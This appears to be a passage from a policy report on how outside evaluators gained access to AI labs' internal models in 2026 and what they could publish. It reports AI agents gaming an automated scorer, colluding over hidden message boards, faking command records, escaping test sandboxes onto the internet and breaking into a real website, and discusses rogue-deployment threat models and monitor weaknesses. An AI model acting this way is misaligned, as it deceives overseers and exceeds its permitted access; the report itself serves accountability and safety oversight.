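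METR conceded that secrecy has some security value, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they don't know exists. Secrecy offers little further protection to a developer about to launch a product. For an internal model, the concern is real, but it is mainly a reason to delay publication, since a tester who keeps quiet about the model does not alert thieves to it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, they depend on whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and on what staff do when they see worrying behaviour. Testers can't learn this by sending prompts to an API.

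Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, but an evaluator inside the company might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff were there and did not prevent it.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The Act requires them to describe their approach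 to using third parties, but it doesn't require them to give outside testers access to their models.

The EU's AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market, so it may not apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which no private evaluator can do. But lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, and they are a slow way to learn about a model that staff are using now. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

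Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that includes a promise about outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this promise as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI describes its own commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls.

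Neither description mentions unreleased models or employee-level access. A company could arguably keep the promise, as described, by paying an auditor to review its controls without letting anyone test a model. The accord makes it harder for a signatory to refuse all outside assessment, but the signatory still decides how much access to give.

### The Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside examination so far of AI used inside the labs began before the accord. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside these companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

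Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company before preparing the public one.

The pilot assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeatable at regular intervals, regardless of product launches. This addresses the problem METR had described a year earlier, that the developer's release schedule determined when a tester first saw a model. In the pilot, METR saw whatever models were most capable during the assessment.

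METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, which a tester can largely measure by giving the model difficult tasks. Motive is whether agents might attempt such actions. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards, and non-public information matters most for assessing this. Two companies could run equally capable models and face quite different risks if one gave its agents broad permissions and rarely checked their work.

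METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It could not have reached this conclusion from released models alone. METR expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially in the coming months, so this early-2026 finding may already be out of date.

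Outside researchers have also tested companies' internal defences more directly. They carried out an embedded red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, and METR worked with OpenAI to stress-test OpenAI's monitors.

The four companies did more than they had to. METR thanked them for giving it more direct access to non-public information than in earlier engagements, and for the substantial effort their staff put into a process that had no template. But participation was voluntary throughout, and a company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

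METR offered that option because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The option probably made joining easier, since a company that disliked the process could leave without embarrassment. It also means readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the participants, so the report is more useful for judging the industry than for identifying the company with the weakest controls.

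### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them. It aimed to narrow the gap between what a company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand about them.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch. That encouragement may matter as much as the hardware, because an outsider with access to thousands of internal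 documents still needs someone to say which ones are important.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data should do little harm to a study of internal use, because the relevant records come mostly from Anthropic's own staff and agents. Excluding privileged information could matter more, because companies often have their lawyers direct the inquiry after a serious incident, which may make some of the most informative documents privileged.

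Because architecture is excluded, METR may have to accept Anthropic's assurances about it, even while working in Anthropic's building. It accepted OpenAI's assurances about the architecture of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Architecture matters because it affects how much of a model's reasoning has to be in text that people can read, and evaluators rely on that text to look for bad intentions.

Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and have more freedom to publish. The third tier adds near-employee access, and UA.News reports that METR is so far the only organisation in it.

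In practice, a reviewer of a risk report starts from Anthropic's account of a risk and looks for mistakes in it, while METR can look for risks that Anthropic left out. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review.

Anthropic has other partners, but their work is at an early stage and their access is more limited. They include Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

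Anthropic compared its approach with banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work but not the inspectors' authority, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or remove the inspectors, while Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it would not lose a fee by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, but it would risk losing its access.

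GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock and several colleagues, argues that embedding evaluators inside a developer also allows deeper assessments under stronger security controls. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in a company office doesn't need copies of sensitive files at home, and the security team can monitor that laptop like any other.

Anthropic gave six outsiders access to its internal systems only months after it tightened weight security and its rules for outside cyber testers. That access may not have included the weights, which a risk assessor may not need.

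### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each of the four assignments needs. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

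| Assessor | Team and duration | Subject | Models and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints; training data; monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; team size not announced | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; transcripts; safety documents |
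| METR | Unknown | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | Unknown | Training runs, through the model's internals | Internal models and systems |

Training records can help outside researchers work out why a model behaves as it does. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, the first of which is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI will let Apollo see results from such training, along with the available reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These records could reveal whether a model hid an error and still received the full reward.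 A tester with only the finished model might notice that it hides errors but would have to guess how it learned to do so.

Apollo's access will be limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI may withhold information on several grounds, including security. If Apollo found signs of a problem in another model, it would need OpenAI's agreement to investigate.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI's terms, quoted at length by the blogger Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), limit the first phase to a single run. There is only a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

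METR had asked for more in October, when it published a proposal for examining the alignment of a developer's internal AI, the company's control over it, and how much it speeds up research. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement is "less expansive" than METR's alignment proposal, Mother Jones reported.

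Goodfire is to embed researchers at OpenAI to analyse the internals of models in training. Private testers have seldom been able to do this with closed models. OpenAI evidently thinks it can allow this, at least for people on its premises, without an unacceptable risk to its weights.

Goodfire's assignment, however, is the weakest of the four as independent scrutiny. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and that description seems fair. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

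Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest published conditions for this kind of access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. The team can use some of its own tools on the models. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so the public will hear from it directly only about models OpenAI has released.

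Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This record would be valuable beyond the pilot because outsiders usually learn what access a tester received but not what it was refused, which makes it hard to tell how much any security measure has restricted outside scrutiny.

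### Which employees may talk

OpenAI also controls conversations between assessors and its staff. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may consult, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Mother Jones reports that Transluce, too, can consult only researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance.

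The rule could help protect secrets, because an employee who doesn't know what an assessor is allowed to learn might reveal an unrelated project. It also prevents engineers from privately telling Apollo about their worries about a model. In its October proposal, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Those messages are more likely than formal documents to show which problems worried people before a decision, and an outsider who cannot read them may not know what to ask.

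### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar commitment. Critics say the November agreements don't provide it. Their best support is a statement from Transluce, one of the assessors, that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

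Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak was one of three safety employees who had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows better than most critics what an outside investigator needs there.

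OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

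Ahmad's description may well be accurate, but Altman promised more than deep access to selected material. An employee can usually follow a problem from one system to another and ask colleagues about it. In its reply, OpenAI explains why it started with more limited access, but it doesn't show that the November terms meet the pledge.

It is less certain whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or only postponed it. Mowshowitz notes that the company linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which he takes as a sign of retreat, though he considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. But OpenAI calls the current assessment a first phase. It and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller one in early 2027 with "broader and deeper" access, though they have not settled the details. If that assessment still restricts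 Transluce to approved staff and selected documents, the case that OpenAI has retreated will be much stronger.

The agreements also fall short of what GovAI recommends. It wants continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and coverage of three areas: how developers monitor internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's four assignments cover alignment well and monitoring in part, but none focuses mainly on agents' permissions. The two assignments with known durations last six weeks and four months.

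### How much has changed since 2024?

In its January 2025 argument, METR described its own past work, and that of Apollo and the British institute, as focused on testing before public release. GovAI likewise describes past outside evaluations as mostly pre-deployment tests through external interfaces. OpenAI's testers had seen some early checkpoints since GPT-4, but in preparation for a launch. Companies may have allowed outside reviews of internal models without disclosing them, so it is safer to say there were almost no such reviews than to say there were none.

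By the end of 2026, outsiders had examined internal models at several companies. They could study monitoring records, training data and internal documents, while earlier testers had mostly seen models' answers.

The outside teams are still small. The published team sizes are six METR staff at Anthropic and six Apollo staff at OpenAI, though Transluce, METR and Goodfire will add to the OpenAI total. A dozen people cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents produce. Three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, and even for that short investigation they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material.

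The incidents of 2026 seem to have helped outsiders gain access to labs' internal models. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to tighten containment, but it also pressured the company to show that someone else was checking its work. Altman made his promise after details of the attack became public. The Frontier Risk Report shows that the move towards outside scrutiny of internal models had begun months earlier, so the attack probably sped it up rather than started it.

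### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta both took part in METR's pilot. This is a considerable change for Google, whose outside testers in 2024 had a safety-trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the pilot was a four-week assessment, not a standing arrangement, and it doesn't show whether either company has since let evaluators work on its premises.

xAI was not among the four named participants. METR lists it as a company that has provided access and tokens, meaning use of its models, for evaluations, research and engineering. That could amount to no more than free use of released products. All three companies signed the White House Accord, which leaves the depth of access to them.

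METR tentatively planned to run a process like the Frontier Risk Report again in late 2026. If it still lets companies withdraw without public notice, a company missing from the next report may have declined to take part, withdrawn partway or never been invited.

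## Who decides what testers may publish?

Developers usually keep some control over what testers publish when the work draws on confidential information. Some agreements let the developer approve the whole text, and others let it remove only particular details. Since October 2026, at least one agreement has let the tester object publicly to such removals. A tester with no agreement can publish what it likes, but it sees little more than any customer does.

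### Approval of the whole text

METR published its evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under the strictest of these terms. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve each text. METR said this was because it had received sensitive information.

In practice the review seems to have been light. METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential information but not judge its conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. Sato wrote that the cuts to METR's GPT-5 report did not affect its conclusions or tone either.

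OpenAI's legal rights went much further and would have let it block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish only the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that rested on information that had become public. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

That freedom might not have covered METR's main conclusion, that the model was not far beyond its rivals, because it relied partly on private benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had little reason to block such a reassuring conclusion. The informal understanding would be tested more if METR wanted to publish something alarming just before a launch.

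### Redaction by the developer

The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public version. METR called this "a meaningful improvement over previous arrangements". It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits after they commented.

Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Companies also removed some details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not always mark where. Readers therefore can't always tell which claims had more evidence behind them than was published.

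Companies could leave the pilot silently, which gave them further control. A company that left could have kept its own confidential information out of METR's report, though METR could still have published one about the others.

### Redactions a tester may dispute

Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR gives the tester firmer rights. According to CNA, Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the removed material.

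If METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed a certain share of test attacks, and Anthropic removed the figure, METR could write that Anthropic had withheld a number readers need to judge the risk. Readers still wouldn't know the number, but they would know to ask for it, and Anthropic would have to defend its decision. Under its approval terms, OpenAI might have been able to block METR's statement about the missing number too.

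Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers with different publication rights. Those in the first tier need approval to publish, though one of them, SecureBio, has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Those in the second can publish without approval and publicly dispute redactions. METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights.

METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic before gaining these rights. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including a summary of what Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have undermined Anthropic's alignment tests. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion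 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A right to dispute redactions may not cover evidence that a company leaves out of its report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see in full. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep that material private.

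OpenAI's embedded assessors work under different terms. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo, so the question of publishing some material may never arise. An assessor who learns something informally from an employee can ask OpenAI for an official statement. That is firmer to cite than an informal remark, but OpenAI chooses the wording. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor "never really worked", the official statement might say that the company was improving its coverage.

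Apollo Research favours public reports assessing specific claims, according to the summary of its September 2026 principles for embedded evaluations. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI rules out such reports on internal-only models.

### Publishing without permission

In early 2025 METR evaluated two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, without the company's involvement. DeepSeek had given METR no confidential information, so it had none to redact. But METR does this kind of work only after a model's release, and it cannot ask the developer how it trained the model or what happened during internal use.

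Even researchers who work without a developer's involvement have wanted more protection. Their main worry was that a company might retaliate against them for testing its product at all. In March 2024, an open letter asked AI companies to protect good-faith research on their models, both legally and technically. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which announced the letter, stressed the need for independent evaluation of proprietary models with millions of users.

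### The Hugging Face investigation

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested publication terms more than an ordinary model evaluation would, because it examined a serious failure at the company granting access. OpenAI announced that METR would assess "the model behavior observed during the incident", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the assessment.

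METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on. They cover which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The last question, added at OpenAI's request, is whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed.

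The agreement did not let the investigators assess how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents had done to security, or whether the company's own investigation was adequate. These exclusions probably limited the report more than the redactions did, because they removed whole subjects.

The analysis also covered a narrow range of dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. Under either account, the analysis left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

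#### From two days to six

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments. It invited them again for 15 and 16 August, after they noted in their second report to the company that the data was incomplete.

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts, so the investigators spent two-thirds of their time on site with a little over a fifth of the material.

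The delay affected what the testers understood. The term "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and they had assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated work among hundreds of others. They also ran out of time to search the fuller set for the agent that had introduced cryptographic signatures for messages. If they had published after two days, the report would have been less detailed and wrong in places.

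OpenAI deserves some credit for the improvement. It supplied the extra data when the investigators pointed out gaps, and it raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators used about $400,000 in free API credits, though METR accepted no payment, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Being able to describe the limits of their data also seems to have helped them, since OpenAI could remove an embarrassing caveat by supplying what was missing.

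The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the investigators, who could read what the model had done, could not rerun it to test their explanations.

#### What OpenAI removed

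The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Those agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Fortune reported that OpenAI had already disclosed the secret message board at a security conference on 5 August, so blocking that part of the report would have gained the company little.

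OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It also limited published direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property. The private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

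The investigators could not always paraphrase what they did not quote. In one passage, an agent that had found a way to fake the record of its commands was considering whether this could fool the scorer. The passage was not among the 30 quotations, and the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so they left it out. With a higher limit on quotations, readers could have judged the agent's words for themselves.

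OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the internal model, again citing intellectual property. This information could help explain the model's behavior. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted". The report notes this cut, so the statement leaves open whether the missing details mattered.

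OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and the investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR says they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their claims and conclusions.

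Their worry was reasonable, because OpenAI had no legal obligation to let them in, and a report that ended all such invitations would have left the public knowing less. But it is a troubling influence on a report about a company's failure. Accurate reports can give quite different impressions depending on what comes first and how blunt the wording is, and readers have no earlier draft to compare with the published one.

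A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. Such a body could set its own scope. That would have mattered here because OpenAI's report covers events before and after the period the investigators examined, but they did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

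### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said that as of 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

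Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on new firms' reports and approve them before publication, which confirms part of the account.

OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is consistent with the Hugging Face report, but less so with METR's statement in its June note on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's staff had to approve the post. OpenAI may have changed its policy over the summer, or it may have been describing how it normally used a broader right.

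Reuters also saw a contract that can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but how much they restrict evaluators depends largely on what counts as confidential. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

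To prevent leaks, the companies were considering having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. Having employees watch would make it difficult to hold the private staff interviews that METR proposed that month. A ban on working at two labs would be easier to justify if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations. An organisation-wide ban would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR later reached agreements with both.

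The evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models. Reuters reports that the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs, and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR partly meet the demands on findings and access. But Anthropic still sets those terms, and a company can influence this year's report without censoring it because it can choose another evaluator next year.

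### Have publication rights widened since 2023?

METR has gained broader rights to publish, mostly in 2026, but it is much less clear that other testers have. The earliest terms are poorly documented, but they may have required METR to submit certain reports for approval, as METR says previous arrangements did.

| Published or agreed | Tester and subject | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR on GPT-5 | OpenAI approves the text |
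| November 2025 | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI approves the text |
| May 2026 | METR on four companies' internal AI use | Each company redacts its own information but cannot approve the report |
| June 2026 | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI approves the text |
| August 2026 | METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI redacts non-public information other than scope and terms |
| October 2026 | METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic makes narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
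| October 2026 | SecureBio on Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic approves publication |
| November 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI | No results about internal-only models |

The improvement was uneven. METR published the Frontier Risk Report without company approval in May, then needed OpenAI's approval for a model evaluation in June. The type of project seems to have mattered as much as the date. Newcomers still need Anthropic's approval. In June 2026, the American administration stopped the government's testing centre from publishing its assessments.

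Deeper access can also give a developer more to redact. A tester that only sends prompts to a public model can usually report everything it learns. If it also receives training details, incident reports and internal test scores, its conclusions will be better informed, but more of them will depend on material it cannot publish freely. The public may then learn only a little more, even if the tester learns much more.

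Some critical findings do become public. In 2026 METR published accounts of outside tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring. Each test lasted three weeks and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A company that wanted to suppress bad news would have had good reason to block either account.

### What testers leave out

Self-censorship is harder to measure than redaction because testers leave the material out before anyone else can redact it. METR acknowledges that it left some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it linked both choices to its need for good working relationships.

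A careful researcher might well have dropped the same claims for lack of evidence. But METR had another reason to drop them, and readers can't tell how often that reason was decisive. METR says it stands by its conclusions, so it is unlikely to have suppressed anything catastrophic. The missing material more likely consists of weak early signs, embarrassing details and evidence that one company is less careful than another.

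Weak signs can matter when they recur. If a testing organisation found one ambiguous case of a model hiding its mistakes at each of three companies, it might publish none of them, judging each too uncertain to justify offending anyone. Together, the three cases could be a good reason to investigate further, but no one outside the organisation would know about them.

More immediately, METR's decision not to compare the companies leaves a company with poor controls under less pressure than if METR had named it.

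METR has been unusually open about these compromises. It also tries to mark which conclusions rest on non-public evidence, as it did in its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. That review drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. Testers that face the same pressures and disclose less may appear more independent than METR simply because readers know less about their terms. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Better publication clauses would only partly solve this problem, because a tester with every right to publish may still hold back if it fears losing access to the next model.

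## When has a security measure directly cut outside access?

Security measures interrupted or reduced outside testing several times in 2026. Interruptions to ongoing tests lasted about five and a half weeks at most. Restricted releases affected more people, because they kept independent researchers away from some new models altogether. In nearly every case, the purpose was to stop a model from attacking real computers or to keep its hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

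### Anthropic's halt to cyber tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July 2026, it began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. After that, outside organisations could not run cyber tests on the company's unreleased models.

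Anthropic has not said when it let external testers start again. It wrote on 31 August that external tests had resumed, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. Reuters reported that it lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic used that phrase for a separate pause in some of its training environments. Anthropic called the pause in its own cyber tests brief, so external testers probably waited longer than its staff did.

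A plausible reason for the difference is that the incidents had happened in a third party's test environment, and Anthropic could inspect its own environments more easily than those of every partner. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of that third party's environment. Still, testers whose environments were sound lost time.

The halt also came shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. If the halt lasted until late August, it covered most of the weeks when outsiders would normally test a model's hacking ability before launch. But it may have ended sooner, and the Financial Times reported that American government testers had access to the model before its release. Anthropic described a halt to cyber tests only, so organisations testing for biological risks or scheming may have been unaffected.

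Testing resumed under new conditions. Besides the rules on isolation and monitoring, Anthropic wants partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for ways around it. Checking this takes time but should make the results more reliable.

The rule on internet access is more restrictive. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the tester and Anthropic must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its agreed limits. If they can't, the test presumably won't go ahead. Realistic tests of attacks over the internet may therefore remain harder to arrange, even though the halt is over.

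### Testers who stopped their own tests

OpenAI's outside cyber testing was also interrupted that summer, in two incidents that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. In both, the outside organisation stopped the work itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute started a test on 25 July with the models' cyber classifiers off and internet access on, so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. It counted 19 incidents in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. The institute thought one cause might be that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet.

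The other tester, Irregular, told OpenAI on 29 July that a misconfigured environment had let models onto the internet. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular paused the evaluations. It also reported related incidents involving other labs' models in the same environment, and Anthropic describes the same coincidence of names in one of its own incidents. A single faulty setup therefore probably disrupted outside testing for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

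OpenAI did not announce a halt of its own, but it promised to review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and incident reporting. On 7 August it added that it would recommend security controls to testing partners for higher-risk work. This was milder than Anthropic's request that its testers commit to a set of practices. But reviewing individual requests can also reduce access, and outsiders would probably not hear about a request that OpenAI turned down.

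Neither tester lost access to OpenAI's models for long. Both examined GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, just over five weeks after they stopped their tests.

### Did the Astra restrictions affect outsiders?

The restrictions that OpenAI placed on work with Astra in August seem to have mainly affected its own staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the restrictions to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. The measures it describes concern monitoring, alignment and containment during training.

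Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that some training and evaluation work was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI was prioritizing safety and alignment work as it moved projects to more secure environments. Outsiders may have depended on some of the paused evaluations, but no outside tester is known to have lost access to Astra.

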